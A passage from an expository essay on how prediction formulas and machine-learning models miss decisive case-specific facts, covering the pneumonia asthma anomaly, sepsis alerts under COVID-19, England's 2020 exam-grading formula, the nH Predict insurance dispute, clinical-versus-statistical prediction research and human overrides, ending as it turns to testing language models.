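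No asthma patient went home on the neural network's advice, so the harm is hypothetical. The lower death rate among asthma patients in these data is well established, since several kinds of model found it. The explanation that they received intensive care is less certain. The 2015 paper presents this care as fact, but in Caruana's later account the doctors say "probably", and the data cannot confirm it because the 46 features don't include treatment. Pneumonia patients with asthma also tend to be younger and less severely ill on arrival than others, which may account for part of the difference in death rates. A later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), was also a retrospective evaluation, which can test predictions against old records but cannot show what happens when doctors follow them.

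### Sepsis alarms in the pandemic

The pneumonia team noticed the problem before any patient was at risk, but the next model was already running in hospitals when the relation it relied on changed.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from data such as vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. The model alerts staff when the score is high. Epic developed it on records from 2013 to 2015, when no patients had COVID-19.

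Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. They write that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The account is first-hand, since one of them chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, but it is only a few lines in a letter to a medical journal and gives no figures.

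Suppose a hospital had 100 patients with a fever before the pandemic, and 30 had bacterial sepsis. Then 200 people arrive with a fever caused by the new virus, and 10 of them also have bacterial sepsis. The sepsis rate among all patients with a fever falls from 30 per cent to about 13 per cent (40 out of 300). A model with its old weights will still treat each fever as it did before.

For most of the new patients, the decisive fact is the viral infection, which is another explanation for the fever. At first it was an unrecorded feature. If Epic had included a column for it, every entry from 2013 to 2015 would have been "no", making it a constant feature. As with the wage fund, whether the pandemic counts as a change of relation depends on whether that column exists. Finlayson and colleagues mention both a change in the patients and a change in what fever means, and both descriptions can be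 correct.

The sepsis model raised too many alarms because it kept giving the same weight to a fact that had become less informative, which is the reverse of the lender's problem.

A study examined alerts at 24 hospitals in four American health systems, including Michigan's. According to the trade news site EHRIntelligence, 21 per cent of patients triggered an alert each day in the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, up from 9 per cent in the three weeks before. The total number of alerts per day rose by 43 per cent, even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent over the study period. Alerts generally increased at larger hospitals, while the change varied more among smaller ones.

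These figures cannot show how many of the extra alerts were false. Some may have been correct, because the virus made many people extremely ill and can itself cause sepsis. Hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, according to the University of Michigan's summary of the research, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Many people who come in for planned operations are fairly healthy, so their absence would have somewhat raised the share of patients with an alert even if the model had worked perfectly. The concern raised in the summary is alert fatigue, in which staff who get too many alarms begin to ignore them. Neither the letter nor the alert counts document a patient harmed as a result.

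The model had serious weaknesses before the pandemic. Andrew Wong and colleagues at Michigan tested it on nearly 30,000 patients and almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, rarely found one that staff had not already noticed, and often raised false alarms, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. The article presents these results together with the switch-off, as though the pandemic explained both, but the hospital stays in the study took place before the pandemic. The results are evidence that the model worked worse at Michigan than its developer's figures suggested, which might reflect differences between hospitals, a different definition of sepsis, or a model that was never very good.

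Epic released a revised version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it would not have helped with the virus, because Michigan's records from 2019 contained no COVID-19 patients either.

Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found another weakness in the original model in 2024. Over the whole hospital stay, it gave patients with sepsis higher scores than patients without it about 87 per cent of the time. When the researchers counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62 per cent, and before a doctor had ordered a blood culture the model did little better than chance. This is probably because it relied on signs that doctors already suspected an infection, such as the tests and drugs they had ordered. Doctors' past decisions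 affected the outcomes in the pneumonia records, since good care kept asthma patients alive, whereas in the sepsis records they affected the features. In both cases, a model can look accurate on past patients but be of little use when a doctor needs it.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The third system used no machine learning. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams, including A levels, the subject exams that most English universities use to select students. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, needed another way to produce grades, so it asked teachers to propose a grade for each pupil in each subject and to rank the pupils in that subject from strongest to weakest.

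For most classes, Ofqual's formula then used the ranking and set the proposed grades aside. It started from the grades that earlier pupils at the same school had achieved in the same subject, for A levels usually over the previous three years. It adjusted these for any difference between the new pupils' earlier exam results and those of their predecessors. In simplified form, the share of pupils at a school who would receive grade $k$ was

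$$P_k = C_k + r\,(q_k - p_k).$$

Here $C_k$ is the share of the school's past pupils who got grade $k$, $q_k$ is the share of new pupils predicted to get that grade from their earlier results and national patterns, and $p_k$ is the same prediction for the past pupils. The number $r$ is the proportion of new pupils whose earlier results were available. Ofqual allocated the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, highest first, and a later step kept the national results close to those of previous years.

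In a hypothetical school, nobody has achieved the top grade, A*, in mathematics for three years. Based on national patterns, its typical pupil has a 2 per cent chance of one. This year's class has 29 typical pupils and one girl whose earlier results give her a 40 per cent chance. Then $C_k$ is zero, $p_k$ is 2 per cent and $q_k$ is (40 + 29 × 2)/30, or about 3.3 per cent. If earlier results are available for the whole class, the formula allots the school 1.3 per cent of 30 grades, or 0.4 of an A*, which ordinary rounding reduces to zero. If the girl's earlier results were typical and she had become outstanding only in the last two years, the formula would allot exactly zero.

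The decisive fact is how good this girl is at mathematics now. Her place at the top of the ranking shows only that she is better than the other 29, and it would be the same whether she were slightly better than them or the best mathematician in the country. Her level is therefore an unrecorded feature for the formula. Ofqual had her teachers' proposed grade, which contained information about her level, but the formula's designers had given that grade a weight of zero for classes of this size.

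Ofqual generally did not follow the teachers' grades because they were far more generous than any previous year's results. About 38 per cent were A or A*, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019, so following them would have made the pupils' grades hard to compare with those of other years. Ofqual did use the teachers' grades in very small classes, where past results are a poor guide to the next group's, and combined them with the formula's results in somewhat larger ones. Small classes are more common in private schools, so their pupils were more likely to keep the grades their teachers had proposed.

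People chose this formula's structure, as Burgess did with his parole scores, but it failed for the same reason a trained model does. Both predict one person's result from other people's results, and the girl's talent could affect her grade only through the inputs somebody had provided. A neural network with the same inputs could have weighed the school's history more subtly, but it could not have determined how well she would have done in an exam.

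Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. Ofqual reported that 39.1 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed: 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three. Another 2.2 per cent were higher. Some pupils lost university places because they missed the required grades. After four days of protests, the government let each pupil keep the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. By then some courses were full, and universities had to find extra room or ask people to wait a year.

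The 39.1 per cent measures disagreement with teachers who, as a group, had been too optimistic, though it is often quoted as the formula's error rate. Many of these pupils would probably have got the lower grade in an exam as well. Nobody sat the exams, so it is impossible to determine how many would have done better. The fault at the imaginary girl's school, though, follows from the arithmetic and not from a survey, because the formula could hardly award an A* at a school without a past one, whatever its best pupil could do.

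### nH Predict and care after hospital

Many older Americans receive the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, through private insurers under Medicare Advantage. When a patient needs weeks in a nursing home to recover from a serious illness or injury, the insurer decides how long to pay. A tool called nH Predict compares a patient's details, such as age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities, with a database of about six million past patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need care and when he or she is likely to leave. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought the tool's maker, naviHealth, in 2020.

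In 2023, the health news site STAT described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The tool estimated that she would be ready to leave a nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a Wisconsin company other than UnitedHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she was still in severe pain and could not dress herself or use a walker without help. A judge later decided in her favour, but by then she had spent her savings on care.

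Nobody outside the company can say for certain which of the five ways applies, because the formula is secret. The allergy could be an unrecorded feature or a rare one, since even six million records may contain few people of Walter's age with this injury and no usable painkiller. The reported facts also fit a third possibility, that the estimate was a reasonable average and the mistake was treating it as a deadline.

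Also, if the database records how long past patients stayed, it doesn't necessarily show how long they needed to stay. Some presumably left because an insurer had stopped paying. The estimate would then reflect insurers' past decisions, much as the pneumonia records reflected doctors' decisions about asthma. If stays that insurers have shortened enter the database, later estimates could become even shorter.

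In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, on behalf of a proposed class of customers. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after 19 days, against his doctors' advice, and his family spent about $150,000 on care before he died the following year. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and pressed its staff to keep patients' stays close to the tool's estimates. They also allege that the tool has an error rate of over 90 per cent, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed.

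UnitedHealth denies this. It says that the tool guides families and carers on what help a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. It also says that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

The 90 per cent figure covers only denials that were appealed, and the complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If that is right, about 20 of every 10,000 denials are appealed and 18 or more of those are reversed. The other 9,980 denials remain unexamined. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials could be far below 90 per cent. It could also be high, because people who are old, ill and short of money often lack the strength to fight an insurer. The appeals alone are consistent with any share of wrong denials from about 0.2 per cent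 to nearly 100 per cent.

A United States Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't separate the effect of nH Predict from the effects of other changes in company policy over those two years.

In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The company's documents had told customers that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and a court can examine whether it kept that promise. He made no finding on how accurate nH Predict is or how the company's staff used it, so those allegations were still unproven at that point.

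That dispute about staff matters because it determines who would be responsible for any error in Lokken's case. If a nurse or doctor examines the patient and can freely depart from the estimate, a missing feature does little harm. If staff must explain every extra day, the average stay of past patients becomes nearly a rule. Medicare's regulations already require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, but the regulations are not evidence that anyone did.

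### Which failures become known

All four systems are known because someone noticed a problem and had a reason to publicise it. The pneumonia team happened to be testing a readable method alongside an unreadable one. Staff in Michigan were receiving too many alarms, the school leavers could compare their teachers' grades with their official ones, and Lokken's family had a bill. Without such a signal, a wrong weight can go unnoticed for a long time. The odd results for chest pain and chronic lung disease went unnoticed in the pneumonia data for two decades.

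Finlayson and colleagues call the pandemic an extreme example and list less obvious ones. A routine update to a hospital's records software can change how a feature is defined, so that a model receives different numbers for the same patient. Such an update is easier to overlook than a pandemic and may never appear in any report. One model for predicting hip fractures depended on which scanner had taken the image.

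Successes are even less visible. Newspapers do not report that a pneumonia model gave no weight to an irrelevant blood test. A patient who received antibiotics an hour earlier because of a sepsis alert may never learn of it, and pupils whose calculated grades matched what they deserved did not protest in August 2020. Four notorious cases are not enough to conclude that such systems usually miss the decisive fact, or that people would have made fewer mistakes in their place.

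To estimate a rate, someone would have to sample decisions at random, including undisputed ones, and check each for a fact that should have changed it. The interviews with the 40 families came closest to this, but those families were not a random sample. The task is harder for decisions than for forecasts, because a decision often prevents anyone from seeing how the alternative would have turned out. For example, a hospital that admits every asthma patient never finds out how they would have fared at home.

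## People against formulas: who handles the exceptional case better

Ofqual could never find out whether its formula or the teachers had judged pupils better, because nobody sat the exams. Where outcomes are known, researchers can give experts and formulas the same cases and compare how often each is right. They have done this since the 1920s, and Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in his 1954 book. He accepted that an expert might notice a broken leg missing from the table. But experts can also imagine exceptions, and may feel as sure of those as of real ones.

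Recht quotes the book's last paragraph, in which a clinician protests that a patient is different from the ones in the table. Meehl's remedy is for somebody to count how often the clinician is right when he makes this claim. Meehl writes that "we would be well advised to ignore him" if he has done worse than the table on those occasions.

### The price of imaginary broken legs

Suppose a table gives everybody a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema this Friday. One person in 1,000 has a broken leg and stays at home, and 90 per cent of the others go. A forecaster who spots every broken leg and predicts zero for those people removes a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81 for each one. This lowers the average squared error across everybody by about 0.0008.

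Now suppose she also wrongly sees a broken leg in 5 per cent of the other cases. Nine in ten of these people go to the cinema, so her prediction of zero has an average squared error of 0.9 for them, compared with 0.09 for the table. The difference of 0.81 raises her average error over everybody by about 0.04, roughly fifty times as much as her successes lower it.

In this example, she gains as much by spotting a real exception as she loses by seeing an imaginary one, so she beats the table only if more than half of the exceptions she sees are real, and only about one in 51 is. Given that rate, the best prediction for a person she has flagged is 88 per cent, so her warning hardly changes the prediction. If a colleague's warnings were right four times in five, the best prediction for the people he flagged would be 18 per cent. Meehl's scoring in effect treats the expert's warning as another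 column in the table.

Fifty false alarms for each real exception may be acceptable if missing the exception is bad enough. A doctor can reasonably order fifty unnecessary blood tests to find one dangerous infection, but a judge who detains fifty harmless defendants for every dangerous one is much harder to defend.

### What follows from scoring by the average

Recht's derivation explains why a formula is so hard to beat when both sides have the same data. Let $S(p,y)$ be the penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$. Group people by their recorded data $x$, and let $n_x$ be the number of people in a group and $q_x$ the share of them with outcome 1. Since everyone in a group must get the same prediction, the average penalty is

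$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S(p_i,y_i)=\sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1)+(1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big].$$

The groups don't affect one another, so we can minimise each bracket separately. Each bracket contains only one fact about the people, their group's outcome rate $q_x$, so the best prediction depends only on that rate and the chosen penalty. With squared error, the best prediction is the outcome rate itself, as it was for the 200 borrowers with a 5 per cent default rate. If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong detention, the judge should detain at a lower level of risk, but that level is still the same for everybody.

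An expert who has no further information about people with identical data can therefore only do worse by treating them differently. If a loan officer used intuition unrelated to who defaulted to give half of the 200 borrowers a risk of zero and the other half 10 per cent, the average squared error would be higher than if every borrower got 5 per cent.

An expert who does have further information is in a different position. Let $u$ be a fact that only the expert knows. It splits each group into smaller ones, and with squared error the largest possible gain from using it is

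$$E\big[(q_{x,u}-q_x)^2\big],$$

the average squared distance between the outcome rates of the smaller groups and that of the group they came from. For broken legs this again comes to about 0.0008. The derivation therefore leaves room for a person to win, but only by a small margin if the fact is rare.

Meehl's rules are meant to close this gap by giving the formula all the clinician's information. If the clinician has reason to think the outcome rates are about to change, the statistician must be told too. Recht adds that if new people's outcomes are completely different from past ones, neither side can do well. This seems too pessimistic about human judgment. When the wage fund closes, a loan officer can work out what this means for borrowers whose employers are failing, even though the formula can't learn it from past cases.

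### The comparisons since 1928

Burgess's parole study was the first such comparison. Recht reports its results for two prison psychiatrists and a simple rule that required at least ten favourable factors. The rule was correct for 86 per cent of the men it classed as safe to release, and the psychiatrists were correct for 85 and 80 per cent of theirs. For predictions that a man would violate parole, the rule was correct 51 per cent of the time, and the psychiatrists 30 and 51 per cent. The rule also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

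In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) summarise 136 studies of this kind, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted one side as clearly better only if the difference was about as large as 60 per cent right against 50. The formula did clearly better in 64 studies, the experts did clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. Experience and years of training made little difference to how the experts did against the formula. In a later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and others, which Recht cites, statistical methods did better in 52 per cent of 48 comparisons, clinicians did better in 10 per cent, and the two were about equal in 38 per cent.

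The experts often had extra information that should have helped them spot exceptions. In most of the 136 studies they knew everything that went into the formula and more, and the formula never had more data than the expert. A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors also had several other test scores, notes from a preliminary interview and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student themselves. Their forecasts of first-year grades were about as good as the equation's for women and worse for men.

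Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts did better than formulas, but the eight studies that favored experts had nothing obvious in common. They attribute these results to chance and to the experts' extra information. They may be right, though the second reason implies that extra information sometimes helps.

These studies are strong evidence about ordinary caseloads but much weaker evidence about exceptional cases, because they score experts on every case. Suppose a clinician recognises the one broken leg among 1,000 patients but is slightly less consistent than the formula on the other 999. Recognising the broken leg improves the clinician's average score by only about 0.0008, so a little inconsistency is enough to cancel the gain. Grove and Meehl also left out some studies in which clinicians could decline to make a prediction, because the clinicians might have skipped the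 hardest cases. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes experts who would make a prediction only when they saw something unusual. A more direct test is to use the formula by default and score only the cases in which a person overrules it.

### Facts that come up in conversation

People often prefer a human decision-maker because they can explain their circumstances to one. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, ask how much this opportunity should be worth. In their model, each person has $n$ yes-or-no features, and an unknown function $f$ turns these into the quantity of interest, such as how ill a patient is. Every evaluator, human or algorithm, sees a few standard features, such as laboratory results. The algorithm also sees a large share of the remaining features, the same ones for every patient. A doctor has time to learn only a smaller share, but talking with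 patients can bring out different facts about each one.

To favour the doctor, Iakovlev and Liang assume that the conversation always brings out whichever facts benefit the patient most. They define the value of context as the gain over an evaluation based on the standard features alone:

$$v(f,x)=\max_{|H|\le \alpha_h n}U(H)-U(\varnothing).$$

Here $H$ is the set of facts that come up, $\alpha_h$ is the share of features the doctor has time for, and $U(H)$ is the patient's payoff when the doctor knows $H$ and averages over everything else.

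This value can be large for a particular $f$. For example, an arrest may mean something different once an employer learns that the applicant is an environmental activist. But the theorem states that under two assumptions the expected value of context falls to zero as $n$ grows. The main assumption is symmetry. Before the conversation, the patient has no idea what any of the non-standard features implies, so relabelling them, or exchanging "yes" and "no", would leave the patient's expectations unchanged. The other assumption is that the outcome doesn't become easier or harder to predict as the number of features grows, though the paper shows that the result holds without it.

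Suppose, for example, that there are 20 non-standard features, and a separate coin toss has set the outcome for each of the roughly one million possible combinations to +1 or −1. A doctor who learns two of the features must still average over 262,144 combinations, and that average is almost always close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. Even the best of the 211 ways to reveal at most two features is expected to move the doctor's estimate by no more than about 0.006. An algorithm that sees 18 of the features averages over only four combinations, so its estimate typically moves by about 0.5.

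Adding features creates many more possible conversations but makes each one less informative, and the second effect is stronger. Iakovlev and Liang conclude that a patient who wants an accurate evaluation should choose the algorithm once there are enough features. If the doctor sees 10 per cent of them and the algorithm 90 per cent, 14 features are enough under a fairly weak condition on the patient's payoff. A risk-averse person whose payoff equals the evaluation should choose the human, because an evaluator with less information gives less extreme evaluations.

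The symmetry assumption is doubtful for most real features. In the coin-toss example, changing one small fact about a patient makes the outcome completely unpredictable again, but in reality similar patients usually have similar illnesses. The assumption also fails whenever somebody knows in advance what a fact implies. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. In a simplified version of this case, mentioning one fact moves the estimate from 0 to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, no matter how many other features there are. The theorem also fails if there are few enough relevant features for the patient to mention them all.

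A broken leg is one of these exceptions, since everybody knows how it affects a trip to the cinema. The liquidation of an employer is another. Under the model, a loan officer has good reason to ask the woman about her job, but little reason to expect much from further facts if neither of them understands how those facts relate to default.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study the opposite situation, in which whoever chooses the facts knows how they are related. An algorithm uses the whole record of a case to choose a few features to show a person. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten features to suit each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing a fixed set. Showing ten well-chosen features even worked better than showing all 43 features other than the price.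 The decision-makers were simulated too, so real people might do less well. Such a tool might stop a loan officer from overlooking a rare entry in a long file, though it can't highlight a fact that nobody recorded.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions test human overrides in a setting with real consequences. An algorithm makes a recommendation based on a defendant's record, and the judge, who may know more about the case, can override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how well judges do this. Its data come from an American city and begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

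These overrides are hard to score because nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The researchers therefore developed methods for estimating how accurate the decisions were when only some outcomes are known.

They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. If these judges did spot some broken legs, they also mistook enough ordinary cases for exceptions to cancel the benefit.

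*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that when the other 10 per cent of judges overrode the algorithm, they improved both accuracy and fairness. These judges must either have information that the algorithm lacks or make better use of what is in the record. For example, a judge might learn at the hearing that a defendant's sister will drive him to his trial, or might realise that an old conviction no longer means much. The judges' higher success rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

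A court could try to let only judges whose overrides are usually right overrule the algorithm, but it would need a long record to identify them, because some judges will look good by luck over a short one. A conventional statistical test needs about 200 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who is right half the time.

Even a well-informed decision-maker may be the wrong person to decide. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, analyses an organisation that can act on an algorithm's prediction or pass the case to an employee who knows more but has somewhat different aims. Suppose a bank wants to refuse loans when the risk of default is above 30 per cent, while its cautious loan officer refuses anything above 10 per cent. The algorithm puts an applicant's risk at 20 per cent.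 If the officer's information would change this to 5 or 90 per cent, the bank should let him decide, because it would agree with him in both cases. If it would change the figure only to 15 or 40 per cent, he refuses the loan either way, so his information has no effect on the decision and the bank does better by following the algorithm and granting the loan.

Xu proves that handing the decision to a person strictly helps only when the person's information could lead to either choice and the organisation would agree with whichever choice the person made. Requiring a human to make every final decision can therefore make decisions worse. Xu assumes that the organisation knows exactly how its employee's aims differ from its own, which few employers do.

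### Cases that look identical to an algorithm

Researchers can test whether experts have information that the data lack by comparing people whose records are identical. If a doctor can tell which of these patients are in danger, the doctor must be using a fact that isn't in the record. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tried this with patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowels. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, estimates the danger from nine features such as pulse and blood pressure.

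When the researchers grouped 2,893 patients by these nine features, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Within the groups, doctors' decisions tended to agree with what later happened to the patients, but the groups were too small for the researchers to identify where the doctors' judgment helped.

The researchers therefore used larger groups, in which patients can have different records as long as the available models can't use the differences. Formally, a group is indistinguishable to a class of models if every model's predictions have a covariance close to zero with the outcome inside that group. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. The test then asks whether the expert's judgments, $\hat Y$, have a covariance with the outcome, $Y$, where the models' predictions have almost none. If they do, adjusting the group's prediction in line with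 the expert's judgment reduces the average squared error by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}\;\ge\;4\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2.$$

The inequality holds because a judgment between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼.

In the bleeding study, the researchers formed seven groups that small decision trees could not usefully divide further. Among 724 patients they had set aside, the doctors' decisions still carried information about who was in danger. Adding these decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but this improvement could be due to chance.

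Whether the doctors or the score did better in the same data depends on the measure. About 42 per cent of the 3,617 patients needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or had to return after doctors had sent them home. Doctors admitted 86 per cent, so only 55 per cent of their decisions were correct by this standard. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been correct 79 per cent of the time. But the doctors admitted 99 per cent of the patients who were in danger, while that rule would have sent more than a quarter of them home.

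One combined policy let doctors decide for a single group and automated the other 86 per cent of decisions. It reduced the share of safe patients admitted from 77 to 54 per cent. But it caught only 97.4 per cent of the patients in danger, and guidelines require at least 99 per cent.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the test to 500 chest X-rays. Eight algorithms and three radiologists looked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Over all the images, neither side was clearly better. But for 148 patients, all eight algorithms predicted a collapse, so they couldn't separate the ill from the healthy. One radiologist correctly identified 84.0 per cent of the ill patients in this group and 42.9 per cent of the healthy ones.

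Those percentages correspond to 89 of 106 ill patients and 18 of 42 healthy ones. The radiologist was right in 107 cases and the algorithms in 106. If the hospital had followed the radiologist in this group, it would have spared 18 healthy people a false diagnosis and missed 17 ill ones.

The radiologist's opinion is more useful as an input to the prediction. About 79 per cent of the patients whom the radiologist called ill were ill, compared with 49 per cent of the rest. Predicting with these two figures instead of using 72 per cent for every patient would lower the average squared error from 0.203 to 0.187, about 8 per cent. This slightly overstates the improvement because the figures are tested on the same patients they were calculated from.

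The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-rays, so they had no unrecorded feature to draw on. They must have read something in the images that the eight algorithms missed, and a better algorithm might learn to read it too. Because the correct answers were the majority votes of five other radiologists, some of the apparent advantage could also come from habits that radiologists share.

In another of their tests, volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve a puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of the photographs was right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best-performing volunteers. Even so, the volunteers' guesses contained information that no small decision tree could extract from the 33 features. A person can therefore be less accurate than a formula overall and still know something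 that would improve it.

### When people hold the decisive fact

A judge's private information is hard to observe, but an experiment can give people a decisive fact and record what they do with it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked 1,083 people online to decide which of 25 imaginary applicants to hire. The participants knew the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All the applicants for engineering were good, as were 60 per cent of those for sales and 40 per cent of those for communications. Participants could look up the number of good and bad applicants for every combination of role and type.

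Someone who made the best use of either fact alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time, but participants without advice were right only 69.5 per cent of the time. They tended to hire from each role in proportion to how many of its applicants were good. This is a poor strategy. Since 60 per cent of sales applicants were good, hiring all of them would be right 60 per cent of the time, whereas hiring 60 per cent of them at random would be right only 52 per cent of the time.

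One group got the recommendations that would have been best if the algorithm had made the decisions itself. These people were right 76.2 per cent of the time, about the same as if they had always followed the advice. They overrode it in about a fifth of cases. Many of these overrides were sensible, such as hiring engineers the algorithm would have rejected, but others were mistakes that cancelled out the benefit.

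Another group did better because the researchers had designed its algorithm around what people already knew. The algorithm took no account of the engineers and gave the best advice for applicants in the other two roles. Participants overrode it more often, in about a quarter of cases, and were right 81.6 per cent of the time, which was better than either people or the algorithm could do alone. A more elaborate version gave no advice about some personality types. A perfect reasoner using it could have been right 96 per cent of the time, but the people who used it were right 80.1 per cent of the time.

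This setting is much easier than a real exceptional case. The decisive fact was always visible, and it applied to 10 of the 25 applicants, far more often than broken legs occur. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the people who began the survey because they failed an initial test of whether they understood the rules. Those who remained could mostly recognise when their own information justified overruling the algorithm, but they also overruled it without good reason.

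Results from other studies are less encouraging. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and others of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone, and people helped by an algorithm. The combination did best in only 16. Guo and Spiess report that a later meta-analysis of 106 studies, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the person and the algorithm. Letting a person override an algorithm is therefore not enough to get the benefit of what that person knows.

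### Does the scoring settle the contest in advance?

Recht thinks the rules of Meehl's contest favor formulas from the start. If predictions are judged by their average score, the best method is the one that uses average outcomes. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of measure determines which method wins. The rules also admit only questions that have a few possible answers and rely on machine-readable facts. A doctor or judge may care about benefits that no score includes, and the person affected by a decision cares more about that decision than about the average. Recht also worries that people who routinely defer to formulas may lose the expertise they need to notice when a formula is wrong.

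The evidence on overrides partly answers this argument. The derivation guarantees a win for the formula only if the person has no additional information, but in most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the experts had some. If they had used it well, they could have scored better on average, as the successful bail judges and the participants with the well-designed hiring algorithm did. Giving up averages wouldn't necessarily protect individuals either. If a forecaster wrongly treats fifty people as exceptions for every real one, some of those fifty may lose a loan or their freedom.

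Recht's objection is stronger when an exception is very rare. Catching the broken leg barely changes the average over the whole caseload, so an institution that looks only at this average has almost no reason to keep a person who can catch it. Scoring the overrides separately solves this problem if there are enough of them. But a loan officer who overrides the formula twice a month would need about eight years to make 200 overrides, and by then the economy may have changed.

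When a fact has never mattered before, nobody has a record of judging it. Meehl's question about the success rate then has no answer, so a bank has to examine the officer's reasons instead. It can check whether the employer is in liquidation and whether the applicant's wages will stop, but it has no similar way to check a feeling that she seems unreliable. We accept the exception for Professor Glotz's leg without any record of past warnings because we can see the plaster cast and know how it affects a person's plans.

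## Tests of language models on cases with one decisive detail

Meehl's table could not use the knowledge that a plaster cast keeps people at home, because that knowledge comes from outside the record of past Fridays. A large language model can use it because this kind of neural network learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including textbooks, news and medical articles, before anyone gives it a particular task. Developers call this stage pretraining.

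A loan officer can give a pretrained language model the sentence "her employer went into liquidation last week", so the fact doesn't need its own column in the data. The model also doesn't need an example of a past borrower with a failing employer and a known outcome, because its training text included many accounts of firms that collapsed and stopped paying their staff.

A language model could help with all five ways of missing a decisive feature. A feature that is constant or rare in the lender's records may be common in the model's training text. Loss of pay and liquidation always coincided among the past borrowers, but a book on insolvency explains how one leads to the other. When the government closes the wage fund, the officer can paste the announcement into the prompt. Someone still has to tell the model about an unrecorded fact, but one sentence is enough. The theorems about past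 cases still hold, because the model's knowledge comes from outside those cases and the lender has to assume that it applies to its own borrowers. The text may also show that a liquidation raises the risk of default without showing whether the risk rises to 20 or 90 per cent.

Language models may still miss a decisive detail, because pretraining also minimises an average error, over words instead of borrowers. In medical writing, a description of a drowsy patient on blood-thinning drugs usually leads to a discussion of bleeding in the brain, and a network that always predicts this will seldom be wrong. The Einstellung effect is psychologists' term for persisting with a familiar solution when a detail of the case makes it wrong. Tests therefore need to check whether a language model uses a relevant fact when a familiar pattern suggests a different answer.

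Most of the tests come from medicine, where a lack of textbook knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly answered between 95.6 and 97.2 per cent of 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam.

### A patient with no brain

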